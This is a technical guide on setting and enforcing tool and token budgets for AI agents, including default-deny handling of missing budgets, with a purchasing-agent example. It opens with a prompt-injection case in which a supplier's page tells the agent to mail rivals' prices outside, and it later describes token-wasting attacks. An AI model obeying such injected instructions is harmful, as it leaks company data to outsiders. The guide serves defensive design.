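Two toolsets that are each safe enough alone can be dangerous together. Suppose a supplier's web page contains an instruction to look up rival suppliers' prices and mail them to an outside address. The purchasing agent follows it, reading the records and sending one message. Both calls are within their budgets, and cutting the mail budget from 20 messages to one would not prevent the leak.

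In 2025 Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things this attack needs: private data, untrusted content and external communication. The operator can prevent the attack by never giving one agent all three. Some developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) already restrict combinations of tools to keep sensitive data away from the wrong services.

To make this a rule that a program can enforce, let *H* be the collection of toolsets that an agent has held at any time in a session, and let *F* be a forbidden combination. The enforcement point refuses to open a new toolset *t* if

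*F* ⊆ *H* ∪ {*t*}.

*H* has to include toolsets that the agent no longer holds. As Santos-Grueiro notes, withdrawing a capability doesn't remove anything from the conversation. An agent that has read the rivals' prices can still mail those prices after it loses access to the records. For the same reason, the operator has to count private data that arrives in other ways, such as in the user's request.

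The rule can prevent useful work. The purchasing agent reads suppliers' pages, consults company records and writes to suppliers, so a strict ban would stop it from doing its job. One solution is to split the task into stages. *Sandlock* (2026), which confines agents' code on Linux computers, supports this. One stage handles untrusted content without network access, and another has network access but never receives that content.

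The stages still have to exchange results, and an injected instruction could be passed along with them. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving untrusted text to a separate model that returns only data in a strict format. For the purchasing agent, that data could be a product number, a price and a delivery date. The stage that reads the company's records and sends mail would then receive only these three short values from the supplier's page, which leave no room for an instruction.

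If dividing the agent isn't practical, the operator can let the mail tool send only to approved suppliers. This keeps the prices from strangers, but a dishonest supplier on the list could still obtain them. Preventing that would require fixed message templates or a person to read each message before it goes out.

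## Choosing the unit and size of each budget

After grouping the tools, the operator has to choose a unit and a number for each toolset's budget. The unit comes first, because even a small budget can permit enormous damage if it is in the wrong unit.

### Units that follow the harm

Each budget should use the unit of harm the operator recorded when grouping the tools: dollars for orders, messages for mail and records for edits.

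Counting calls is easier than counting records, and it works for the purchasing agent as long as its edit tool changes one record per call. But suppose a developer adds an option to edit every record that matches a filter. A call with a careless filter could then change 10,000 records while using only one call from a budget of 50, whereas a budget of 50 records would block the edit.

To refuse the call, the enforcement point needs a count of the records it would change, which the filter doesn't contain. The enforcement point can run the filter as a read-only search and count the matches, but the records might change before the edit runs. It is safer to have the database make the edit provisionally and cancel it if it changes too many records. The operator can also remove the filter option and require the agent to list each record.

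Mail and orders are also easy to undercount. A message to 500 people should count as 500 messages. An order for a $20 monthly subscription with a three-year minimum commits the company to $720, so the enforcement point should charge $720 against the budget. A tool that can do harm in two ways may need two limits, and some systems combine limits on tokens, dollars and calls in a single contract.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan tested how well step limits control spending by running an agent stuck in a retry loop under the limits of three common frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and comparing the bill with a cap of $0.0054. The step limits worked as designed, but the bill exceeded the cap by as much as 1,395% with an Anthropic model, which wrote longer replies. The sums were tiny, but the same ratio would apply to a larger cap.

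### Caps, totals and rates

Besides the period total and the per-call cap, an operator can set a *rate limit*, which restricts how quickly the agent can make calls. It is in effect a second budget with a very short period.

| Limit | Example | Loss it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call cap | $200 per order | A single large order, whether a mistake or a fraud |
| Period total | $40 of lookups per day | A long series of small calls |
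| Rate limit | 60 lookups per hour | The loss before someone notices and steps in |

A $200 cap on each order has the same gap as ScopeGate's ceiling on each payment if there is no limit on the total, since the agent could place $200 orders all day. With only a $500 limit on the total, the agent could spend the whole $500 on one bad order.

A rate limit mostly gives people more time to intervene. A loop that makes one lookup per second uses up the $40 budget in under seven minutes. With a limit of 60 lookups an hour, the same loop takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so someone has a fair chance of stopping it during the working day. Without the daily total, that limit would still allow 1,440 lookups a day, or $144, for as long as the loop lasted. The operator should base the limit on the busiest hour on record, since an agent that compares many suppliers at once may need a burst of lookups.

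*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence against attacks that waste an agent's tokens, also keeps these limits separate. In its tests, each run has a limit on total tokens and can last at most 2,100 seconds, with up to 100 model calls and 400 tool calls. Each tool call can last at most 120 seconds. A tool call may use no tokens, so a token budget alone would not limit how many such calls an agent makes.

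### Sizing a budget from normal use

The purchasing agent makes about 250 lookups on a normal day and made 360 on its busiest. At $0.10 each, those 360 lookups cost $36, so the operator rounds up and sets the daily lookup budget at $40. That allows 40 more lookups than the agent has ever made in a day. Orders peaked at $430 in a day, so their daily budget is $500.

A $25 budget, based on a normal day, would refuse lookups whenever the agent was busier than usual. A $400 budget, chosen "to be safe", would never block legitimate lookups, but a loop could waste the full $400 before being refused.

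The busiest day on record is a better guide when the record is longer. If the days are all alike and *n* are on record, the chance that the next one sets a new high is about 1/(*n* + 1). With 20 working days on record, that is nearly 5%, or about one day a month. With 60, it is 1.6%. The margin above the peak covers most of these new highs. Days often differ, though, so the record should include a month's end and any seasonal rush.

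The operator should also avoid software that recalculates the budget from recent use, because a slow leak or a patient attacker would raise that use and the budget with it. A person should approve each increase.

To do its work, an agent needs a budget at least as large as its normal use. If the company can't accept losing that much, the operator should set a lower budget and have a person approve anything beyond it.

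A tighter budget reduces the possible loss but refuses more legitimate work. If legitimate daily orders exceed $400 on one day a month, $300 on four days and $200 on eleven, lowering the daily budget from $400 to $200 increases the number of days with refused orders from one to eleven.

| Daily orders budget | Days per month with a refusal | Most that one bad day can cost |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | $500 |
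| $400 | 1 | $400 |
| $300 | 4 | $300 |
| $200 | 11 | $200 |

Suppose also that on each of those days an employee spends $15 worth of time placing the refused order by hand. Cutting the budget from $500 to $400 then costs $15 a month and saves $100 whenever an attack or fault uses up the whole budget. The cut is worthwhile if that happens more than about once every seven months. Cutting the budget again, to $300, adds three refusals and costs another $45 a month, so it is worthwhile only if an attack or fault uses up the budget more than once every ten weeks or so. A company that expects this to happen once a year should keep the $500 budget. If a late order could stop a production line, a refusal costs far more than $15, which further weakens the case for a tight budget.

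### Reset periods

A daily budget limits the loss per day, so the total loss depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed. If an injected instruction starts placing orders on Saturday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the attacker gets $500 on Saturday, $500 on Sunday and another $500 just after midnight on Monday.

A longer period can be worse. The agent places about $4,700 of orders a month, so a monthly budget of $5,000 would cover the same work, but an attacker could spend all of it on the first morning. Adding a weekly budget to the daily one is better. If the weekly budget is $1,500 and resets at 9 a.m. on Monday, a typical week's orders leave an attacker about $440 to spend over the weekend instead of $1,500. If the agent has no work at weekends, the operator can set the weekend budget to zero.

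If a budget resets at a fixed time, an attacker can also spend the full amount just before the reset and again just after it. With a $500 daily budget that resets at midnight, an attacker could spend $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 at 12:01 a.m. A rolling window prevents this by counting everything spent in the previous 24 hours, but the system then has to store the time and amount of each call in that period.

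### Why model costs are hard to predict

The purchasing agent's own model also costs money to run, and a budget for it is harder to size than one for orders. The price of an order appears in the call, but nobody knows how many tokens a task will take until it ends.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran an agent on 500 programming problems, four times each, with eight models from 2025. For a given model and problem, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The agent used more tokens on average on problems that human experts expected to take longer, but the link was weak. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

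The models were poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the problem and estimate how many tokens it would use before it started the task. The estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and they were consistently too low. Two of the models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task. Newer models may do better, but an operator shouldn't set a budget by asking the model what it needs.

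Most of the cost comes from the input that the agent rereads at every step. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, express this as a rule for adding up the cost of two successive stretches of a run, A and B. Let *L* be the length of the input when a stretch starts, *n* its number of model calls, *g* the number of tokens by which it lengthens the input, and *b* its cost beyond *n* × *L*. For the two stretches together,

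*b* = *b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B · *g*_A.

The last term is the cost of rereading what A added in later calls in B. If the purchasing agent reads a supplier's page of 5,000 tokens and then makes 20 more model calls, the page adds 100,000 input tokens to the bill. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading was still the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

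TokenCast uses this rule to forecast how many tokens a run will use, and updates the forecast after each call. The early forecasts are weak: on programming tasks with GPT-5.4, those made before the run started were off by 144,000 tokens on average. Forecasts of the remaining token use, made after calls had completed, were off by 80,000.

Even so, the forecasts can save money. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs and compared a fixed token budget with a rule that stopped runs according to the forecast. The forecasts saved 21.3% of the tokens while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. The replay didn't show whether the completed runs had solved their problems, so some may have been worthless. A forecast is a reasonable way to stop a hopeless run early, but the operator still needs a fixed budget for the runs it gets wrong.

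A fixed total may also harm the agent's work less than expected. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Much of the extra cost of the expensive runs came from viewing and editing the same files again.

### Estimating the cost of one call

*Token Budgets* compares three ways of estimating how much money to set aside before each model call.

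| Estimator | Amount set aside, relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Static: length of the request in bytes, with a safety margin | 4 to 6 times | Negligible |
| Adaptive: a tighter version of the same estimate | 2.11 times (median) | Negligible |
| Direct: a count of the tokens before the call | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The average overstates the typical gap between the static and adaptive estimators. On average, the static estimator set aside 6.20 times what a call actually used, but the median was only 2.51 times, because a minority of calls had very large overestimates. Direct counting is much more accurate, but it would add about a minute over 40 calls.

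The system returns the unused part of each estimate after the call, so a high estimate doesn't raise the bill, but it does make the end of the budget unusable. Khan tested the static estimator in Rig, a framework for building agents, with 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The system served 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only $0.0404, because the remaining $0.0096 couldn't cover the estimate for another call. The budget should therefore cover the expected spending plus one full estimate. If the whole budget is smaller than one estimate, the agent can't make any calls.

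Hidden reasoning makes the estimate much less certain. Many models write out intermediate reasoning that the customer pays for but doesn't see, and Khan says it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Khan treats these tokens as outside the limit on a call's output, which would make any estimate based on that limit unsafe.

That isn't true of every provider. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the output limit covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. Setting the limit therefore gives an operator an upper bound, but a loose one, since the reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of tokens before it writes any answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. At $15 per million tokens, the system would set aside 37.5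 cents for every call, including those that cost less than a cent.

Khan's warning fits other settings better. When Claude 4 models reason between tool calls, Anthropic's *extended thinking* lets the reasoning allowance exceed the usual output limit, up to the whole context window of 200,000 tokens. Operators have to check which limit applies for each provider and model.

Newer Claude models also accept a token budget for a whole task, but Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as advisory. The model sees a countdown and can use it to finish in an orderly way. The feature doesn't refuse calls when the countdown reaches zero, so it can supplement an enforced budget but can't replace one.

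### Bounded Autonomy: grants fixed before the run

*Bounded Autonomy* sizes token budgets in much the same way as the lookup budget above, by measuring normal use, adding a margin and keeping the total fixed. It also deals with an attacker who repeatedly makes the agent fail, hoping each retry will bring a new budget.

Before a run, a trusted program outside the model loads a fixed plan of subtasks. Each subtask has its own permitted tools, completion test and token account. The agent can work as it likes within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or otherwise change the plan. The program decides whether a subtask is complete by checking the company's records, such as its order database, and ignores the agent's claims. The next subtask can receive tokens only after the program finds the current one complete.

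Chen and colleagues calculate the size of a grant from runs without attacks. They first work out how many tokens each subtask needed to have available at the start:

*Y* = max( Σ *c*ⱼ , maxⱼ ( *c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ ) )

Here *c*ⱼ is what call *j* used, and *q*ⱼ is the most it could have used, which is its input plus the longest permitted output. Suppose a subtask made three calls that used 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens but could have used 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000. The subtask used 12,000 tokens in total, but *Y* is 19,000, because before the third call it had used 7,000 and had to set aside another 12,000 for that call.

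For each training task, the researchers take the largest *Y* among its subtasks. The 95th percentile of these figures is the baseline. To find the margin, they divide the tasks into five groups, compare each group with a baseline calculated from the other four, and record by how much each task exceeded it or fell short. With *n* tasks, the margin is the difference that ranks ⌈0.95(*n* + 1)⌉ from the bottom. The baseline, recalculated from all the tasks, plus this margin gives a reference figure *Ŷ*. When a subtask opens, its grant is

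*B* = 1.02 × max(*Ŷ*, *q*₁),

where *q*₁ is the most that its first call could use. If the grant doesn't fit within the subtask's own cap and what remains of the run's total, the program stops normal work and doesn't issue a smaller grant.

The method needs at least 19 tasks, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of tasks and the calibration is undefined. One of the five areas in the tests had only three training tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they set its grants. The reference figure is also the same for every subtask in an area, so an easy subtask gets as much as a hard one, and an attacker can waste whatever the easy one doesn't need.

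All these figures are fixed before the run. The program records each grant under the subtask's permanent identity and issues it only once. If the agent retries, restarts, makes a new plan or goes by a new name, it is still working on the same subtask and does not get another grant.

Such a strict rule would end many tasks at the first serious fault, so the system keeps 10% of the run's tokens in a recovery pool. All the subtasks share this pool, which is never refilled. The whole run gets at most three recovery attempts, whether or not they succeed.

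Chen and colleagues tested Bounded Autonomy on 127 simulated customer-service tasks, mostly in telecoms, retail, airlines and banking. They compared it with an agent that followed the same plan but had no token limits, verified completion or recovery pool. Without attacks, the two performed about equally. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of the tasks and their token use differed by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Bounded Autonomy completed 86% of the tasks and the other agent 83%, and Bounded Autonomy used 1.4% fewer tokens.

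The researchers then tried three attacks. These are the results for Qwen with each attack at its strongest:

| Attack | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text added to the conversation up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
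| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The system saved the most where one huge result would otherwise have stayed in the conversation and been charged for repeatedly. It saved little against false errors, which used few extra tokens. Differences of 3 or 5 points amount to only four to six tasks and may be chance. The 14-point drop, from 57% to 43%, is more serious because an attacker who can't drive up costs may still be able to stop the work.

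Averaged over all attack strengths, removing the recovery pool cut the share of completed tasks from 58% to 21% for added text, from 64% to 23% for padded results and from 55% to 31% for false errors.

The comparison agent had no token budget, so the tests can't show whether calibrated grants work better than one cap on the whole run. Bounded Autonomy also limits the size of tool results, and that limit may account for much of the saving against padded results. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence.

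An operator can adopt one grant per task without the rest of the system. If the purchasing agent normally needs 20 lookups for a purchase, the operator could cap each purchase at 25 of the day's 400 lookups, including retries. A supplier's page that made the agent keep restarting the same purchase would then waste $2.50 instead of $40.

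## What a missing budget should mean

The purchasing agent's refunds toolset has no budget entry, so the enforcement point refuses every refund. Other software could treat a missing entry as "no limit" and let the agent refund any sum. An operator who set four budgets carefully but forgot the fifth would then have left a dangerous toolset unrestricted. The developer therefore has to decide what a missing budget means before the operator sets any budgets.

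### Five states that software confuses

When a program looks up the limit for refunds, it can find five different things.

| State | What the budget file contains | Safe reading |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Nothing about refunds | Refuse, and tell the operator |
| Zero | Refunds: $0 | Refuse |
| Null | Refunds, with the amount left empty | Refuse, and report a faulty entry |
| Unlimited | Refunds: "unlimited" | Refuse until someone writes a number |
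| Inherited | Refunds: same as orders | Draw on the orders budget, or refuse if it has no number |

*Null* marks a value that nobody has supplied. It often gets into a budget file by accident, for example when someone saves a form with the amount box empty.

An agent can't issue a refund if the budget for its refund tools is missing or set to zero. A zero shows that someone decided to block those tools, while a missing budget may be an oversight. If operators enter zero for every toolset the agent shouldn't use, they can treat any toolsets without a budget as ones they still need to consider.

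A budget is finite, so "unlimited" isn't one. It is also hard to store. JSON, a text format that many programs use for settings, can't represent infinity as a number, so developers use null, −1 or a very large number instead, and another program may read the substitute differently. KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy worked on, rationed processor time through "meters". As Jonathan Shapiro explains in *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS* (Shah, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, only the top meter, kept out of reach inside the system's core, held an infinite number of ticks.

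Inheritance causes trouble because it can mean either sharing a budget or copying it. Suppose orders have a $500 budget, and the operator adds a toolset for rush orders with its budget set to "same as orders". If the program copies the number, the agent can spend $500 on orders and another $500 on rush orders. Sharing is the safe reading because both toolsets count toward one running total, so the agent can still spend at most $500. *Concordat* also rules out a worse case, in which an agent with a limited budget hands work to another agent whose budget is unlimited.

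The entry should also name its parent, because there may be more than one possible parent. LiteLLM is a gateway between a company's programs and its model providers, and its users can have a personal budget as well as a share of a team's budget. Version 1.94.0 began applying the personal budget to requests that a user made with a team's key. According to the release note for version 1.94.1, which reversed this change, users who had spent their personal budgets could no longer use their team keys, even when the team had money left. They also couldn't open most of the administration dashboard, because its login counted as a team key.

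### A check that permits only a number

In the following check, a call can run only if the lookup ends at an explicit positive number.

```
check(call):
    toolset = toolset_of(call.tool)
    if toolset is missing:                     refuse
    entry = budgets[toolset]
    if entry is missing:                       refuse
    if entry names a parent:
        entry = budgets[entry.parent]          # same limit, same running total
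        if entry is missing:                   refuse
        if entry names a parent:               refuse
    if entry.limit is not a finite number:     refuse   # null, "unlimited", NaN
    if entry.limit <= 0:                       refuse
    if call.amount is not a finite number:     refuse
    if call.amount < 0:                        refuse
    room = entry.limit - entry.used
    if entry has a cap:                        room = min(room, entry.cap)
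    if call.amount <= room:                    allow
    refuse
```

The word "allow" appears once, and any case the developer didn't foresee reaches the final "refuse". An error partway through should also count as a refusal. Inheritance goes up only one level, which prevents two entries from naming each other in a loop.

Python counts the value `true` as the number 1, so the test for a finite number has to exclude it explicitly. Otherwise, if someone mistakes the refunds entry for an on/off switch and writes `true`, they will create a budget of $1.

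### How "no entry" becomes "no limit"

A developer can undo all this with a single default value. In Python, the natural way to look up a limit is

```
limit = budgets.get("refunds", infinity)
```

which returns the second value if there is no entry for refunds. Developers add such defaults so that the program won't crash when it meets a toolset it doesn't know. The program doesn't crash, and every toolset without an entry gets an infinite budget. Changing the default to zero fixes the fault.

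A *truth test* causes a similar fault. Many languages let a programmer use any value as a condition, and in Python zero, null and an empty list all count as false. A developer who wants to skip the comparison where there is no limit might write

```
if limit and used >= limit: refuse
```

If the limit is zero, the condition is false before the program reaches the comparison, so the program never refuses. An operator who enters $0 to turn refunds off therefore removes the limit on them.

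In April 2025, LiteLLM's code for provider budgets put no limit on a provider that had no budget entry or a budget of zero. But if the entry had a period and a null amount, an earlier line in the same function removed the provider from the list of candidates. A null amount therefore blocked a provider that a budget of zero would have left unlimited, which is probably the opposite of what an operator would expect. The sample settings in the file use a budget of a trillionth of a dollar, which does block the provider, but only after the first request.

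Software can also ignore a budget that has reached zero because the agent spent the money. The software that ran agents in an early version of *Concordat* did this with a dollar budget, and its developers fixed the fault in the next version.

Some products deliberately treat a missing budget as "no limit". LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes this behavior for keys, whose budget is null by default. This can defeat limits that the operator did set. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes a feature that sends requests to a second model once a key has spent its budget for the first. If the second model has no budget entry, LiteLLM treats it as unlimited, so a key that has used up its budget for the first model can keep spending on the second without limit.

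### Kubernetes: two readings in one system

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines in small units called *pods*, supports both readings of a missing budget. It divides the cluster into *namespaces*, typically one per team. An administrator can give a namespace a quota object that limits its total processors, memory, storage or number of pods.

An ordinary quota applies only where somebody has created one, so a new Kubernetes namespace without a quota is unlimited unless something else restricts it. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* even suggests using this gap deliberately, by limiting the "testing" namespace to one processor core and 1 GiB of memory while letting "production" use any amount. Deleting a quota also removes the limit, so the documentation advises administrators to restrict who can delete or change one.

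Some resources are too sensitive to leave unlimited when no quota exists. For example, a team that gave all its pods a very high priority could crowd out everyone else. A Kubernetes administrator can name such a resource in a setting called `limitedResources`, and a namespace can then use it only if it has a matching quota object.

The documentation works through an example with a priority class called "cluster-services". The administrator lists the class under `limitedResources` and creates one matching quota, in the namespace `kube-system`. Kubernetes then treats a new pod as follows:

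| Priority class of the pod | Namespace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, or some other class | Any | The new rule doesn't apply |
| cluster-services | kube-system | Allowed, if it passes the quota check |
| cluster-services | Any other | Refused |

Deleting the quota would now block use of the class in `kube-system` too. In an ordinary namespace, the same mistake would remove the limit. This difference is the main reason to refuse an agent's tool calls when no budget exists.

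Two details are less suitable for copying. Somebody has to maintain the `limitedResources` list, so a sensitive resource that nobody thought to add stays open. An agent's enforcement point should refuse calls to any toolset without a budget, not just to those on a list of dangerous ones. Also, the sample quota for "cluster-services" contains no figure, so it allows the class in `kube-system` without capping it, much like a refunds entry with the amount left empty. A budget check should require both the entry and a number.

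Even when a budget exists, a request may not state how much it will use. If a Kubernetes namespace has a quota for processors or memory, each new pod has to state how much it needs, and Kubernetes may refuse one that doesn't. With a quota for temporary disk storage, Kubernetes accepts a pod that states no amount and leaves it out of the count. The same choice arises when an order has no price. The pseudocode refuses the order, because counting it as zero would let it through whatever it cost. Administrators can have Kubernetes fill in a default amount for pods that state none. An enforcement point could similarly charge an unpriced order at the full $200 cap, but that is safe only if the supplier can't bill more than $200.

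### seL4: no budget, no processor time

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, designed a version for *mixed-criticality* systems, in which vital and less important programs share a processor. On a drone, for instance, a failure in obstacle detection could be catastrophic, while a failure in route planning would only lead to a poor route.

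The kernel runs programs as *threads*, and a thread can run only with a *scheduling context*. This is an object that contains a budget *C* and a period *T*, where *C* ≤ *T*. The thread can use the processor for at most *C* out of every *T*, so its largest share is

*U* = *C* / *T*.

Gernot Heiser, one of the designers, gives the example of a drone's network driver in the discussion that Shah started. The driver has to respond within microseconds, so it gets a high priority and can interrupt the control loop whenever it needs to. But its budget is 3 microseconds in every 10, so it can't take more than 30% of the processor, even if it gets stuck in a loop.

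seL4's tutorial *MCS Extensions* explains that a thread doesn't run if it has no scheduling context or if its context has no time in it. A thread that has used up its budget waits until the kernel replenishes that budget. In Real-time Mach, an older system, processor reserves were optional. Threads that had no reserve, or had exhausted theirs, ran after the others in whatever time was left. Applied to money, the same rule would let the refunds toolset spend whatever the other toolsets hadn't, even with no budget of its own.

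seL4 also separates creating a budget from funding it. A program with some free memory can create scheduling contexts, but they start with a budget of zero. Only the holder of a special capability for that processor can set a higher figure. An operator can adopt this division directly. The script that installs a toolset may create its entry with a budget of zero, and only a named person can change the zero. Installation then never enables anything, and nobody has to remember to create the entry.

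The one exception to the rule that a thread needs its own context is a *passive server*, a shared service that runs on its caller's context. Its running time comes out of the caller's budget, and the context returns to the caller when the service finishes. This is inheritance by sharing, with the parent known for every call. For the purchasing agent, a currency converter used for both lookups and orders could charge its fee to whichever toolset called it and would need no budget of its own.

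seL4 is known for mathematically proved code, but its mixed-criticality design is less settled. Heiser wrote in May 2026 that the design has awkward corner cases, that the current implementation may not always behave correctly, and that work on a formal model had recently begun. The rule that a thread can't run without a context doesn't depend on how those cases are resolved.

### Is the budget itself the permission?

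In seL4, a scheduling context gives a thread the right to use the processor. The thread needs other capabilities to read a file or send a message. An agent's refund budget is more ambiguous. It could itself grant permission to issue refunds, or it could only limit refunds that the operator has permitted elsewhere.

In the simpler design, used so far, giving an agent a budget for a toolset also gives it permission to use that toolset. The operator can withdraw a toolset by deleting its budget entry, and there is no separate list of permissions that could conflict with the budgets.

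Yingqi Zhang takes the other side in *Agent libOS*, writing that a budget "does not authorize the operation it measures". The system admits an operation only if six conditions all hold:

admit = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ (policy or person) ∧ budget ∧ primitive

The symbol ∧ means "and". For an order by the purchasing agent, the conditions would work like this:

| Condition | What it requires | When it would stop the order |
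|---|---|---|
| Live | The agent's process is active | The operator has shut the agent down |
| Capability | The agent has permission for this operation on this resource | It has no permission for the purchasing account |
| Ceiling | The current task allows the operation | Today's task is only to compare prices |
| Policy or person | A fixed rule or a human approves | A manager rejects the order |
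| Budget | The cost fits what remains | Only $40 is left for a $60 order |
| Primitive | The call goes through the controlled function that touches the resource | The agent tries to reach the supplier another way |

No condition can stand in for another. A manager's approval doesn't make up for a missing capability, and a $500 budget doesn't permit a purchase if the task is only to compare prices.

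The two designs differ when a toolset has a budget but no permission. Suppose an accountant adds $100 for refunds to every agent's budget file, intending only to cap refunds by the agents that handle returns. If a budget also grants permission, the purchasing agent can now issue refunds. Similarly, a template that gives every toolset a starting budget of $50 would give an agent access to all of them. Under Zhang's rule, the purchasing agent still can't issue refunds because it has no capability for them.

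Requiring a second list makes the system safer, but it also makes it refuse more legitimate toolsets. Suppose, for illustration, that each list wrongly includes 1% of the toolsets that should be closed and wrongly omits 1% of those that should be open. If the mistakes are independent, adding the second list reduces the share of should-be-closed toolsets that are open from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the share of legitimate toolsets that the system refuses nearly doubles, from 1% to about 2%, and with six lists it would be almost 6%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same person may fill in both lists from the same template, so the real gain in safety is smaller.

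Separate conditions may also fail because a developer, knowing that permission is checked elsewhere, decides that a toolset with no budget has nothing to measure and lets the call through. LiteLLM's null default works this way, since the key grants access and the budget is an optional limit on it. Zhang's formula prevents this only if the budget condition is false when the entry is missing.

An agent should not be able to use a toolset that has no budget, whether the operator keeps a single list of budgets or also requires a separate permission. The choice between those two designs probably matters less. With five toolsets and one person in charge, a single list is easier to keep right. The operator should also require a separate permission where different people control money and access, or where a toolset can do as much harm as one that issues refunds.

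### Null and the empty list

The ceiling in *Agent libOS* shows why a missing value can't have one safe meaning everywhere. The person or program that launches a task can attach a ceiling, which is a record of the outside effects the task may have. If the record omits the effects field or sets it to null, the ceiling adds no restriction. If the field contains an empty list (`[]`), the ceiling denies every outside effect. The system distinguishes these cases explicitly because a missing value and an empty list both count as false in Python, so a truth test would treat them alike.

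In an older format of the same record, an empty list meant no restriction, the opposite of what it means now. When the system converts old records, it preserves their original meaning. It can't copy an old `[]` unchanged, because a task that could do everything would then be able to do nothing. It would be more dangerous for a program that still followed the old format to read a new record's `[]` as permission for everything. Budget files therefore need a version number too, and the enforcement point should refuse a version it doesn't recognize.

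A missing field can safely mean "no further restriction" only if some other required entry still limits the call. A null ceiling can be read this way because a ceiling only narrows what capabilities have granted, and without one the agent still needs a capability for each operation. The same is true of the per-call cap, since an orders entry with no cap still limits the agent to $500 a day. But where a budget is itself the grant, or is the only limit on the total, no other entry limits the call if the budget is missing, so the call should be refused.

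That backing can be weaker than it looks. If nobody writes a ceiling for a task, Agent libOS automatically creates a record that doesn't restrict any permission the operator grants later, so the ceiling condition passes without limiting anything.

### New tools, renamed tools and expired budgets

A correct budget file can become wrong when the agent's tools change. Zhang's principle is that an agent may gain new things to ask for without gaining the authority to do them. In *Agent libOS*, loading a new skill, writing a new tool or connecting to a new server changes what the model can request without changing its permissions over existing resources.

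Toolsets should list their tools by exact name, so that the check refuses a new tool until the operator assigns it to a toolset. Suppose the purchasing agent's lookups toolset instead includes "every tool from the data service", and the service later adds a tool that buys annual subscriptions. The new tool could then use the lookups budget, which nobody intended for it.

A tool can also change without changing its name. If the service rewrites its price-lookup tool so that it places an order when stock is low, checking the tool's name against a list won't reveal the change. Agent libOS stores a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's specification, and checks it again immediately before the call. If the specification has changed, the old permission no longer applies. A digest wouldn't detect a change in the server's code that leaves the specification the same, so an operator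 still needs some trust in whoever runs the server.

Renaming a tool is mostly harmless when a missing entry means refusal, because the tool just stops working under its new name until the operator updates the list. If a missing entry means "no limit", calls made under a new name are not limited by the budget. LiteLLM therefore has to match each model budget against several forms of the model's name, including those that begin with a provider's name.

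Renaming a toolset can reset its budget. If "orders" becomes "purchases" at noon and the program creates a new entry, the agent gets a second $500 that day. The entry needs a permanent identifier that stays with the running total, like the one Bounded Autonomy gives each subtask, and the name should be only a label.

A budget can also come to an end. Suppose a supplier recalls a product, and the operator gives refunds a budget of $100 until Friday evening. On Saturday the toolset should be closed again, which takes one more line in the check:

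```
    if entry.expires is in the past:           refuse
```

Some programs delete expired entries to keep the file tidy. That is safe if a missing entry means refusal. If it means "no limit", deleting the $100 refunds budget when it expires on Friday evening lets the agent issue unlimited refunds.

The end date also has to be separate from the daily reset, which renews a budget instead of ending it. In LiteLLM, when an administrator raises a team member's budget in the ordinary way, the increase applies to every later period too. A temporary increase ends automatically at its own expiry time.

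Restoring a backup can bring back an expired budget. If the operator restores Thursday's files the following Monday, the refunds entry returns with them. This does no harm if the entry contains its end date, but an entry that lasts "two days from loading" would start again. A budget that the operator withdrew early is harder to handle, because Thursday's copy has no record of the withdrawal. When *Agent libOS* starts a new process from a saved state, it checks the saved permissions against the current ones and drops any that have since expired or been revoked. An operator can do the same by keeping a list of withdrawn budgets outside the backup.

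Closing a budget blocks only new calls. Kubernetes likewise leaves existing pods running when an administrator lowers a quota. If the agent took out a monthly subscription while the orders budget was open, the supplier will keep charging after the budget closes until someone cancels the subscription.

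## Checking and charging each call

An agent can overspend even when every toolset has a correct budget entry. Two calls may check the same balance at the same time, or a call may time out after the supplier has accepted the order. To prevent this, the enforcement point reserves money in the *ledger* before each call and records the outcome there afterwards. The ledger is the authoritative record of what each budget holds, has reserved and has used.

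### Two orders at once

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $350 of the day's $500 for orders, so $150 is left. The model requests two $100 orders in one reply, and the operator's program handles them in parallel. If the program checks the balance first and updates it only after sending the order, the steps can interleave like this:

| Step | First order | Second order | Balance in the ledger |
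|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read $150, approve | | $150 |
| 2 | | Read $150, approve | $150 |
| 3 | Send | Send | $150 |
| 4 | Write $150 − $100 | | $50 |
| 5 | | Write $150 − $100 | $50 |

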